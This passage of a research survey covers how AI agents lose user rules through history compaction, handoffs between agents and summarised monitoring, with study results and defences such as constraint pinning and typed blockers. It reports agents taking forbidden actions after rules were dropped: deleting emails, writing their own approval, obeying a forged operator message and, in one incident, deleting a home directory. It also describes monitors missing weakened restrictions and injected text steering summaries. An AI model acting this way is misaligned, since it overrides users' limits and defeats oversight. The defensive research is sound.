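| GLM-4.5 | 72% | 26% | 70% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85% | 33% | 73% |

On three of the four models, the best substitutes were ordinary tokens with internal representations similar to those of the reserved ones. Source-aware encoding therefore can't prevent a model from treating ordinary tokens as role markers, although it does prevent outside text from producing real ones. The tests covered self-hosted models, where the operator controls the tokenizer.

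The protection also disappears if software saves the prompt as text and later tokenizes the whole string again, because the imitated markers then become reserved tokens. A log has to store the token IDs along with the text for anyone to reproduce what the model received.

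## Rules lost when an agent's history is summarised

Compaction can also lose a rule the user gave, even if every message keeps its correct role. In the sales office, the employee's first message included "Ask me before anything goes out". If the agent had gone on to read several hundred emails, the harness would eventually have replaced that message with a summary. The agent would then have known about the rule only if the summary repeated it.

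### When and how harnesses shorten the history

A harness usually compacts an agent's history when it fills 90% to 95% of the context window (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). Some compact much earlier, because models handle long inputs less reliably. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's advice to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

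The summarisation prompt in Salle and colleagues' harness lists finished work, current work, files being changed, next steps, technical decisions, and "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Anthropic's default prompt is more general, covering anything that would help the model continue the task. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses a prompt with a separate heading for constraints and preferences. All three prompts are meant mainly to help the agent continue the task, and a summary can do that well while omitting a rule that doesn't affect the next step.

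Other methods treat an early rule differently:

- Truncation keeps the newest messages and deletes the rest, so a rule from the first message is among the first things to go.
- Hierarchical summarisation condenses the history in blocks and then condenses the block summaries. A rule has to survive every stage.
- Keeping the oldest and newest turns and cutting the middle preserves a rule in the opening message, but not one that the user adds halfway through.

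Harnesses can combine methods of shortening an agent's history. The one in *Avalon-M1* (2026) first replaces old tool results with a placeholder. If that doesn't free enough space, it summarises the older messages, places the agent's mandate ahead of the summary and lets the agent look up earlier details in a stored trace. Many agents keep such a trace, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that they act on the shortened history from then on.

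A rule can stop working even if it remains in the summary. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) distinguishes between rules that are missing, weakened, or attached to the wrong object. In the sales office, "check with the user where possible" would be a weakened rule, and "ask before emailing suppliers" would apply to the wrong people.

### Seven models before and after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents stop following rules after their history is compacted. Each of the nine tasks opens with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of harmless work follows, then a request that the agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. The agent responds with a single tool call, which software checks for a violation, such as an outside address in the recipient field.

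Seven models ran every task three times under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. The table shows how often they took the forbidden action in three of the conditions, with 27 runs behind each model's figure:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
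| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi took the forbidden action more often after compaction than when they had never received a rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task seem normal while leaving out the rule. The difference could also be due to chance, since DeepSeek took the action in 16 runs after compaction and 10 runs without a rule.

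Another model then checked whether the shortened histories of five of the agents still contained the rule. Some of these runs tested deliberate deletion, in which outside text in the history influences what the summariser leaves out. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 cases where it survived, but broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing. A keyword search covering all seven models gave similar rates of 1% and 43%.

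The models that wrote the worst summaries might also have been the most likely to break rules, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen therefore edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model took the forbidden action in 60% of runs when the summary lacked the rule, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

The 30% figure depends on how much the harness shortens the history, and Chen deliberately set a tight word limit. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Among the methods of shortening the history, truncation led to violations in 38% of runs, hierarchical summaries in 36% and ordinary summaries in 26%. Keeping the oldest turn led to none, as expected, since every rule came at the start.

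Existing software showed the same problem in small tests of 20 runs each. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke it in every run. Rules in the system message are safer, because many harnesses never compact that message. In a comparison on three models, compaction didn't increase the violation rate for rules in the system message, but raised it by 50 percentage points for rules in a user message, 45 for rules in the agent's memory and 33 for rules in a tool result.

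### Swapping the summariser and the agent

GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in the main test. This could mean that it follows rules unusually well or that it writes unusually good summaries. To separate the two, Chen had each of three models continue from summaries written by each of the others and by itself. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, with 15 runs per cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
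|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in about half of the runs that started from another model's summary, so its good record came mostly from its own summaries. The summariser has a larger effect than the agent, with the average violation rate ranging from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents. Chen slightly overstates this in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

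An operator who tests only the agent model can miss the main source of risk, particularly if the harness uses a cheaper model to write summaries.

### Company rules and general safety norms

Five of Chen's nine tasks involve rules that an organisation might set, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in languages other than English. The other four involve general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by an average of 50 points for the organisational rules and 6 points for the general norms. The largest increase was 67 points, for the language rule. Violations of two of the general norms did not increase.

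Models often refuse to disclose private data or switch off audit logs even without a written rule, because their training covers such cases. It doesn't cover one company's rule that deployments are allowed only in a certain region. The difference therefore shows that losing a written norm does little harm if the model has already learned to follow it in training, not that summaries preserve safety norms any better. A safety test made up of widely shared norms would detect little of this problem.

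### What summaries leave out

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 460 emails. The user asked for suggestions about what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then wrote something like "Keep going."

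The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%, close to Chen's 38%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. These percentages are rough because the sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times.

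Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. Agents can still break a rule that is in their context, however. In one of the 13 sessions the agent wrote its own approval, and in another it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

Wang and colleagues also placed one of 15 rules at the start of long sessions and checked whether it survived compaction. On average, 17% of the rules did, but that figure includes two methods that kept almost nothing, one of which retains only the last five turns. GPT-5.4-mini, using OpenClaw's request, kept 98% of the rules in research sessions but 7% in chats. The researchers had built each chat by joining many separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an early rule as part of a conversation that had ended.

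The length of the history and the position of a rule also affected whether the rule survived. Summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so a longer history left less room for each detail. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's request, 36% of rules in tool-use sessions survived if they came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised survival by up to 14 percentage points.

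Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real work. They took 44 coding sessions between people and Claude Code, extracted 269 instructions that were still in force, and had a model check the next summary for each one. About 81% survived. Losses depended on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Add a warning under this condition | 6% |
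| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 36% |
| What to leave alone | Don't touch this file | 37% |

Instructions on how to work were about six times as likely to disappear as specifications of what to build. A second judge model found more losses overall, 24.5% instead of 19%, but the same broad pattern. The two studies' results differ partly because the largest group in Salle and colleagues' sample describes the product itself, while Wang and colleagues tested only side conditions. Even so, about 64% of the instructions on how to work survived in the real sessions, which suggests that the 17% average is too pessimistic for a good summariser in a coherent session.

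Repeated compaction makes the losses worse, because each new summary draws on the previous one. In Chen's test, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules through a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints.

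Some of that rise may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The two GPT models also summarised their history far more often, so they probably account for most of the later summaries.

### Why task scores miss the loss

Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens for agents that reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small models. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. Frequent compaction lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's scores on reproducing papers but not on rebuilding programs.

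These tasks tolerate compaction well because the goal never changes and the agent can open its files to see what it has built. But the ban on using the internet exists only in the context, so the agent can't recover it from those files if the summary omits it. Losing the ban doesn't lower the score either, because a downloaded program can pass the same tests as one the agent wrote.

When the researchers gave a score of zero to runs that broke a rule, average scores fell as the number of compactions increased, from 0.03 below the task average with no compaction to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. But runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more time to break a rule, and each group had few violations.

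Checking a summary against the agent's next steps can also miss lost rules. The Slipstream system lets the agent continue from the full history while another process writes the summary. A judge model then checks that the summary contains what the agent needed for the steps it took during that time. Slipstream raised task success by up to 8.8 points. But the check covers only two to four steps on average, so it may pass a summary that omits a rule the agent doesn't need until later.

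Whether a missing rule does harm in ordinary work is less certain than Chen's results suggest. Salle and colleagues found that agents that had not cheated before their first compaction broke a rule before the next summary in 0.6% of cases when the latest summary omitted it, and in 0.3% when the summary included it. In the Claude Code sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 missing instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 surviving ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly broke the programming rules before any compaction. Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe actions in 90 trials of a separate test, and concludes that a missing rule doesn't by itself establish unsafe behaviour.

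The results are compatible because Chen's runs all end with a request to do the forbidden thing, while half of the missing instructions in the coding sessions never became relevant again. A monitor that samples ordinary traffic could therefore find few violations even if most of the rules had disappeared. The risk would become visible only when someone requested something that a missing rule had forbidden.

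### Pinning rules and extracting them

Constraint pinning stores rules separately so that the summariser can't change or drop them. The harness copies each rule into a buffer, inserts the exact text into the new context after every compaction and checks that it is there. In Chen's tests, the pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after compaction. The method also worked when 15 irrelevant rules accompanied the relevant one. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full history.

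When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, agents broke the rule in 17% of 60 runs. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this to 10%, a difference of about four runs. The note and the false message are both text in the same context, so the agent can't verify which has the operator's authority. Chen concludes that real changes to the rules need a separate channel that conversation text can't imitate.

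The harness also has to identify which rules to pin, and Chen limits the method to rules that the harness can quote. Wang and colleagues propose using a small model to find them. The model checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last. It also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret a phrase like "do that going forward", and the list of rules found so far, so that it doesn't add duplicates. The harness attaches the list to every summary.

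This separate extraction kept 90% to 95% of the rules across the three kinds of session. Telling the summariser to preserve all constraints worked less well. In chats, it raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another, compared with 90% for the extractor. The extractor's task is easier because it processes one message at a time and doesn't have to balance rules against the rest of the history.

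Extraction reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a company policy that the agent found in a document. The retention figures also don't count instructions that the extractor wrongly treats as permanent. A working system would need to remove rules that the user withdraws. For rules the harness already has, Santos-Grueiro recommends inserting the exact text of all of them before each action. If they don't fit in the reserved space, the harness should stop instead of shortening them.

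### Rules that fade without being deleted

Agents may also stop following a rule that is still in their context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, attributes this to attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when producing the next one. In this explanation, an early rule receives less weight as text accumulates.

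Gamage's agents read eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session, and the harness never compacted the session. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 always included the incident number, but it obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have missed the bullet points.

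The evidence for the attention explanation is limited:

- Most of the decline came from the ban on bullet points. Mistral obeyed three of the other four prohibitions at least 87% of the time throughout.
- Another model, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any point.
- Gamage couldn't measure attention directly. An agent that had used bullet points once might also have been copying its own earlier replies.
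- In two models, adding descriptions of cloud-computing tools increased failures, but neutral descriptions of similar length had less than half the effect in one and none in the other. The amount of text is therefore not the whole explanation.

Chen's results show that deletion can cause violations on its own. Agents that could see the rule in the full history never broke it, although GLM's uncompacted history had only 5,900 tokens, too few to rule out fading in longer ones. Wang and colleagues' longer sessions allow a rough comparison of the two effects. In the first three rows of the table, gpt-oss-120b chose between a response that followed a rule and one that broke it. In the last, it responded freely in tool-use sessions, with six of the rules. Each figure is the share of responses that complied:

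| Sessions | Rule repeated after the summary | Rule in the full history | Rule given before compaction | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 98% | 65% | 59% | 46% |
| Research | 95% | 71% | 54% | 49% |
| Chat | 94% | 59% | 55% | 51% |
| Free responses | 100% | 73% | 32% | 28% |

The rule is still present in the second column, so the drop from the first column comes from distance and length. The further drop in the third column comes from compaction. Distance caused a larger drop than compaction when the model chose between two responses, but compaction caused the larger drop when the model responded freely (42 points compared with 26). Both effects therefore matter at around 100,000 tokens, and avoiding compaction would not fully protect a rule.

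Repeating rules helps with both problems. Pinning repeats them only after a compaction, and a long stretch of text may follow before the next one. Gamage suggests repeating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for one model and every 10 for another. These intervals are based on when compliance fell below half, so an important rule would need repeating much sooner.

A guard model that reads the agent's context can still compare an action with a rule that has faded from the agent's attention, but if a summary has dropped the rule, the guard needs the user's original message from storage. Santos-Grueiro also recommends that the harness store each rule as a structured record of who may do what under which conditions, and that software check every tool call against it. This safeguard depends on neither the agent's attention nor the summary. In the sales office, the check could block any call to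 `send_email` until the employee had approved the message.

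## Warnings and limits lost when one agent briefs another

An agent that takes over work from another starts from a handoff, such as a summary, a plan or a brief, and normally has nothing to compare it with. If the handoff omits a warning, the receiving agent has no sign that the warning existed. By contrast, when a harness compacts an agent's history, it usually still has the user's original messages and can restore a lost rule.

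### Why the receiving agent lacks the transcript

Developers usually withhold the transcript on purpose. Splitting work between agents keeps each context short, which saves money and avoids the errors that long inputs cause, and copying the whole transcript would cancel that benefit. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems in which one model plans and another looks things up, gives an example of the problems that missing context causes. The planning model requested GDP figures from the World Bank's website. The second model couldn't open the page because the site's robots policy blocked it, but didn't report the failure, so the first kept sending requests that failed the same way.

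Agents can use another agent's transcript well if they receive it. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents played short text games with hidden rules. A fresh agent given the complete record of earlier games did about as well as one that had played them all itself, so the loss comes from what the handoff leaves out.

A weaker model may leave out more. Wang and Mannby (2026) found in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* that a strong model reading files in Claude Code always pointed out when a suspicious document lacked the usual sign of its origin. When a cheaper model read the files and reported back, it mentioned this in only about half of its reports.

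The email in the sales office contained two signals that a handoff can lose, and the employee's request contained a third. "Internal only" restricts who may learn about the price rise. "Ask me before anything goes out" sets a requirement that must be met before an action can go ahead. "Not confirmed" expresses uncertainty.

### Facts that outlive their restrictions

For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios set in areas such as scheduling, HR and customer support. Each scenario's transcript mixes facts the next agent needs with private details and with markers that limit how the information may be used. Most of the 72 markers restrict the audience ("for the coordinator only") or forbid a disclosure ("do not include in the final report"). The rest are hedges and claims of ownership, such as "Alex told me this privately".

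One model wrote a handoff from each transcript, and a second model gave each marker a score of 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. A handoff that kept "for the coordinator only" but turned "do not mention the appointment" into "use discretion" would average 0.675. The second model also scored the necessary facts on this scale. On 100 items, it agreed with human labels 92% of the time.

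The abstract reports that marker survival fell from about 0.80 in open-ended summaries to about 0.57 under a 25-word limit, while the facts survived. The starting figure is close to the result for one model, DeepSeek, and the other two started higher:

| Model | Markers, open-ended summary | Markers, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
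| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Under the 25-word limit, the models left out between 25% and 39% of the markers completely, but none of the facts.

The transcripts averaged 29 words, and summaries without a hard length limit were on average at least as long as the originals. The open-ended results are therefore weak evidence about summaries of long transcripts. A tougher test used 493 agent records from PrivacyLens, a privacy dataset. Marker survival was 0.47 in open-ended summaries and 0.28 in summaries that cut the length by 80%, while fact survival stayed at 0.95 or above.

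It isn't clear why models drop restrictions so readily. They may treat restrictions as background and facts as substance. Wang and colleagues tested this by labelling the same markers "instructions" instead of "context", which changed survival by about 0.07 at most and sometimes lowered it.

### Vague and explicit wording

A marker that survives the handoff may still be too weak to prevent disclosure. In a second experiment, the handoff always contained the private detail, and only the wording of the marker varied. Each model produced 48 outputs per wording. The first number in each cell counts outputs that contained the private phrase or a listed alias. The second comes from a judge model that also looked for reworded disclosures.

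| Marker in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 / 48 | 38 / 47 | 35 / 48 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 / 44 | 24 / 36 | 18 / 31 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" the detail | 6 / 10 | 5 / 6 | 2 / 1 |
| The detail "is confidential" | 2 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| "Do not disclose" the detail | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

The biggest drop in leaks is between "use discretion" and a polite request not to disclose something specific. A summariser that shortens a specific ban to "use discretion" therefore still passes on a warning but loses most of its protection. The abstract's claim that explicit constraints keep leaks under 15% holds for the first count but not the second, where GPT-5-mini leaked in 17% of cases when the handoff called the detail confidential.

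A handoff can also prevent leaks better than the original transcript. When a single agent read the original conversation with its explicit markers, GPT-5-mini leaked the private detail in 20 of 48 cases and DeepSeek in 11. When a handoff attached an explicit marker to the detail, GPT-5-mini leaked it in two cases and DeepSeek in one. But models seldom add a restriction that nobody stated. In a manual review of 40 handoffs, only three added any caution about the private fact.

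### A typed list of permitted audiences

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the markers with a typed field. They gave each fact a list of the audiences allowed to receive it and instructed the receiving agent to mention the fact only to those audiences. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 cases each, and Qwen leaked in four.

The protection depended on the list being correct. When the researchers reversed the permissions, the three models leaked in 44, 38 and 35 cases, about as often as with no restriction. Misspelling the field name caused 23, 18 and 14 leaks. With 5% of the audience labels wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in two cases and DeepSeek in three. With 30% wrong, they leaked in 11 and 15.

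The researchers derived the correct lists from their own annotations, so the test shows what a perfect list could achieve. Models that filled in a typed format themselves did not reliably preserve more markers than they did in open-ended summaries. Marker survival was slightly worse for GPT-5-mini (0.94) and Qwen (0.85), and slightly better for DeepSeek (0.83).

The typed list also did not beat clear language. In the same test, with an explicit written marker, GPT-5-mini never leaked, and DeepSeek and Qwen leaked once each. The practical advantage of a typed field is that software can read it and block a disclosure without relying on the model, as the section on trust labels explains, but in this experiment the model had to apply the list itself.

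### Requirements that turn into advice

A handoff can repeat a requirement word for word but no longer present it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a company that wants to send a summary about a vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent finds that the security team hasn't approved it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality to complete later. The next agent acknowledges the gap but still asks for the summary to be sent.

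Such a handoff mentions the condition but doesn't enforce it. To remain in force, a condition has to stop the action until someone meets it. Sun and colleagues describe a blocker of this kind with four fields, shown here for the sales office:

- *Stop status*: the agent must not send the notice.
- *Prerequisite*: the employee's approval is missing.
- *Authority*: only the employee can give it.
- *Fallback*: the agent may save a draft and ask.

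They ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each, a reviewer with the full record identified the blocker, a second call wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action from a fixed list. The reviewer was right every time, so any failure came later. The table shows how often the blocker lost its force and how often the last agent chose a forbidden action, for six of the ways of writing the handoff:

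| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 77% | 61% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97% | 32% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76% | 33% |
| Put a plan ahead of it | 65% | 29% |
| Compressed it but kept the fields | 28% | 0% |

These rates don't measure how often ordinary agents weaken a blocker, because the researchers set up each framing deliberately. They also told the last agent that caveats were no reason to stop, which makes a weakened blocker more dangerous than it might otherwise be. The models also differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose one in 58% of episodes when it reasoned before answering.

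To test a repair, Sun and colleagues ran 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through both versions of the last agent. Without the repair, 85.2% of the 128 runs ended in a forbidden action. When the researchers restored all four fields, none did, and the agent recognised the blocker in 99% of runs, up from 6%.

The stop status mattered most. When the repair omitted it, recognition fell to 41% and 7% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Omitting any other single field caused no forbidden actions. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite cut them to 73%. Reminding the agent that approval was missing therefore did little unless the handoff also made clear that this was a reason to stop.

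### What a monitor of final actions misses

Sun and colleagues then left the same 64 handoffs unrepaired and told the last agent to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6% (two of 128 runs). But 95% of the handoffs still contained a weakened or missing blocker.

Monitoring only final actions would suggest that the problem had almost disappeared, but wouldn't show that safety now depended entirely on the last agent's instructions. If an agent without the authorisation check received the same handoff, or if someone saved the handoff to memory and reused it a week later, the missing approval would again look like a formality.

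Handoffs can also damage a restriction before any agent violates it. In one comparison, light summaries weakened a quarter of the blockers but caused no forbidden actions. With an ordinary two-step handoff, every blocker lost its force and 54% of episodes ended in a forbidden action. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a run a "near miss" if a restriction has weakened or disappeared before reaching the agent that acts, but the agent hasn't yet broken it. Near misses could warn an operator early, but only if the monitor reads the handoffs.

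Final outputs sometimes improve as the record gets worse. In a test with three handoffs, Wang and colleagues let each agent recall only part of the previous agent's work. Marker survival fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third. Yet leaks sometimes became rarer, because the later handoffs had also lost the private facts.

### Uncertainty behind a definite answer

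Short summaries often lose written expressions of doubt. Under the 25-word limit in *Facts Without Rules*, hedges such as "not confirmed" scored 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek, compared with about 0.81 for limits on the audience. Only claims of ownership scored lower. There were only 14 hedges, so the exact figures are uncertain. The style of a hedge may also matter. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which examined summaries of Japanese videos, found that compression mainly removed conversational hedges and left formal ones more prominent.

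An agent can also be unsure without writing that it is. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this uncertainty disappears whenever an agent has to commit to one output. Suppose an agent choosing between three search queries gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. If it sends the most likely query, the search tool receives the same text in both cases.

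When one agent turns an uncertain choice into a well-formed query, tool call or JSON field, the next agent trusts it because it looks finished. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering. By the data processing inequality, an agent that receives only the query can't recover uncertainty that the query leaves out.

Shi and colleagues propose sending the output with a "latent carrier", a signal taken from the model's internal activations before it committed to an answer. Software could reduce the activations to a risk score, convert them into a few extra input vectors for the next model, or pass some of them on directly. They argue that activations can preserve the source of the doubt, such as weak evidence or an ambiguous question, which a single score can't.

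The evidence comes mainly from one small model, Qwen-1.5B, answering questions with a web search tool. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and treated widely scattered answers as a sign of uncertainty. They then tested how well a separate predictor could use different kinds of handoff to identify the uncertain cases.

| What the handoff contained | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
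| Answer and a score | 0.67 | 77% |
| Answer and a description of the doubts | 0.79 | 79% |
| Answer and internal activations | 0.87 | 89% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 79% of the questions were highly uncertain by the paper's strict definition, so if the predictor used the same definition, labelling every case uncertain would have been as accurate as using the written description. The AUC is a better measure, and it suggests that a plain description recovers about two thirds of what the activations add.

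This experiment measures whether uncertainty can be recovered, which is easier than showing that agents make better decisions with it. The paper also reports that receiving agents were less overconfident when they got an uncertainty signal, but that comparison doesn't show that activations work better than words. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the models must be compatible if the next agent uses the activations directly. It would also do little for a monitor that reads text, unless software translated the signal into something readable.

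### The same handoff in prose and in typed fields

In the sales office, a more careful first agent might have written this brief to the second:

> Please get the K-40 notice out to customers. The price goes up 12% on 1 March, though the supplier may still send final details. The sales team likes to see these first, and it's best to be discreet about the supplier's email.

A trace of every signal remains in the briefing, but none would reliably stop the second agent. "Internal only" has become advice to be discreet, the employee's condition reads like a preference, and the doubt about the price is now only a doubt about details.

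A typed version could combine the audience lists from *Facts Without Rules* with the four blocker fields. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what company agents may do, adds separate fields for verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known limits of the evidence.

```json
{
  "task": "Draft a notice to K-40 customers",
  "verified_facts": [],
  "unverified_claims": [{
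    "text": "The K-40 price rises 12% on 1 March",
    "source": "d.reyes@halvorsen.example",
    "evidence_limit": "Supplier wrote 'probably' and 'not confirmed'",
    "allowed_audiences": ["sales-office"]
  }],
  "blocker": {
    "status": "stop",
    "forbidden_action": "send_email",
    "prerequisite": "Employee approves the notice",
    "authority": "employee",
    "fallback": "Save the draft and ask the employee"
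  }
}
```

Software could stop `send_email` until the employee approves the notice, as with the structured rules that Santos-Grueiro recommends. The software would also find that customers aren't on the list for the price claim, so approving the notice alone wouldn't be enough. A monitor could check both conditions without interpreting "likes to see these first".

The typed version is longer, and the first agent has to fill it in correctly. If that agent wrote "k40-customers" in the list of audiences, the record would be valid but still permit the leak. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by making the first agent copy each requirement word for word from the user's request and add a condition that code can test. Software then discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request. This catches invented requirements, but not missing or misread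 ones.

In tests with Qwen3-8B, code that checked decisions against these lists caught 79% of the decisions that broke a requirement, compared with 59% for a model doing the same job. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the code caught every such decision, so the misses came from errors in extracting the requirements.

### Longer chains

Many systems have more than one handoff. In *MasDrift*, Xu and colleagues gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval, such as issuing a payment. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervisors did so in 2.7% of tasks, and teams with three levels did so in 19.8%. The deeper teams also had more agents and made more tool calls, so depth may not explain the whole increase. Networks of equal agents took reserved actions in less than 1% of tasks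 but finished only 86% of the tasks, compared with 97% for the supervised teams.

Xu and colleagues connect this to an incident in July 2026. A user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the whole file system, access that the user's request had not authorised.

A chain of agents performs worse when information is repeatedly summarised along it. In Liu's games, eight agents each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. In the ten games that showed the strongest effect for GPT-6.1-Sol, the later agents scored 1.65 out of 5. When the writer of each note could also read the full record of earlier games, the score rose to 3.47, even though the notes did not get longer. A single agent that played all eight times scored 4.24.

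Across all 56 games, access to the record recovered about 60% of what the same model lost in the chain. Asking for a structured ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help. Liu concludes that a note can hold only what its writer has already worked out, so clues that make sense only in combination disappear with the earlier records. Explicit warnings may survive better than the rules in these games, which agents had to discover. But a warning sign in an agent's work can also consist of several harmless-looking events, and a typed field can't record a pattern that nobody has noticed yet.

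Restrictions also survive better when software refers back to the user's original request. Xu and colleagues compared two defences in *MasDrift*. The first checked every pending action against that request, which reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed a policy down the chain, which each agent could narrow but not widen. This defence blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 points.

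## Monitors that read summaries instead of originals

Many monitors also read summaries, either because a model's developer releases nothing else or because full transcripts are long and expensive to process. A summary can leave out the same warnings and conditions that a handoff does, so the monitor doesn't see them. Reading the full transcript isn't always safer, though, because monitors also make errors on long transcripts.

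### Four tiers of access to a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, divide access to this reasoning into four tiers. Each step away from the model's internal computation can remove something a monitor needs or add something misleading:

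| Tier | What the monitor reads | What the step to this tier can remove | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Internal activations | | |
| II | The raw reasoning text | Influences on the answer that the model never wrote down | A plausible justification that played no part in the answer |
| III | A summary or filtered version | Hedges, changes of mind and corrections | False coherence and unsupported claims |
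| IV | The explanation shown to users | Detail that makes the text less clear or conflicts with a policy | Persuasive wording |

In the sales office, the second agent might reason, "The brief doesn't mention approval. Someone has probably cleared this, so I'll send it." A summary could shorten this to "Confirmed the task and sent the notice", which leaves out the agent's doubt. The employee might then read the explanation "I've sent the approved price notice", which adds an approval that never happened.

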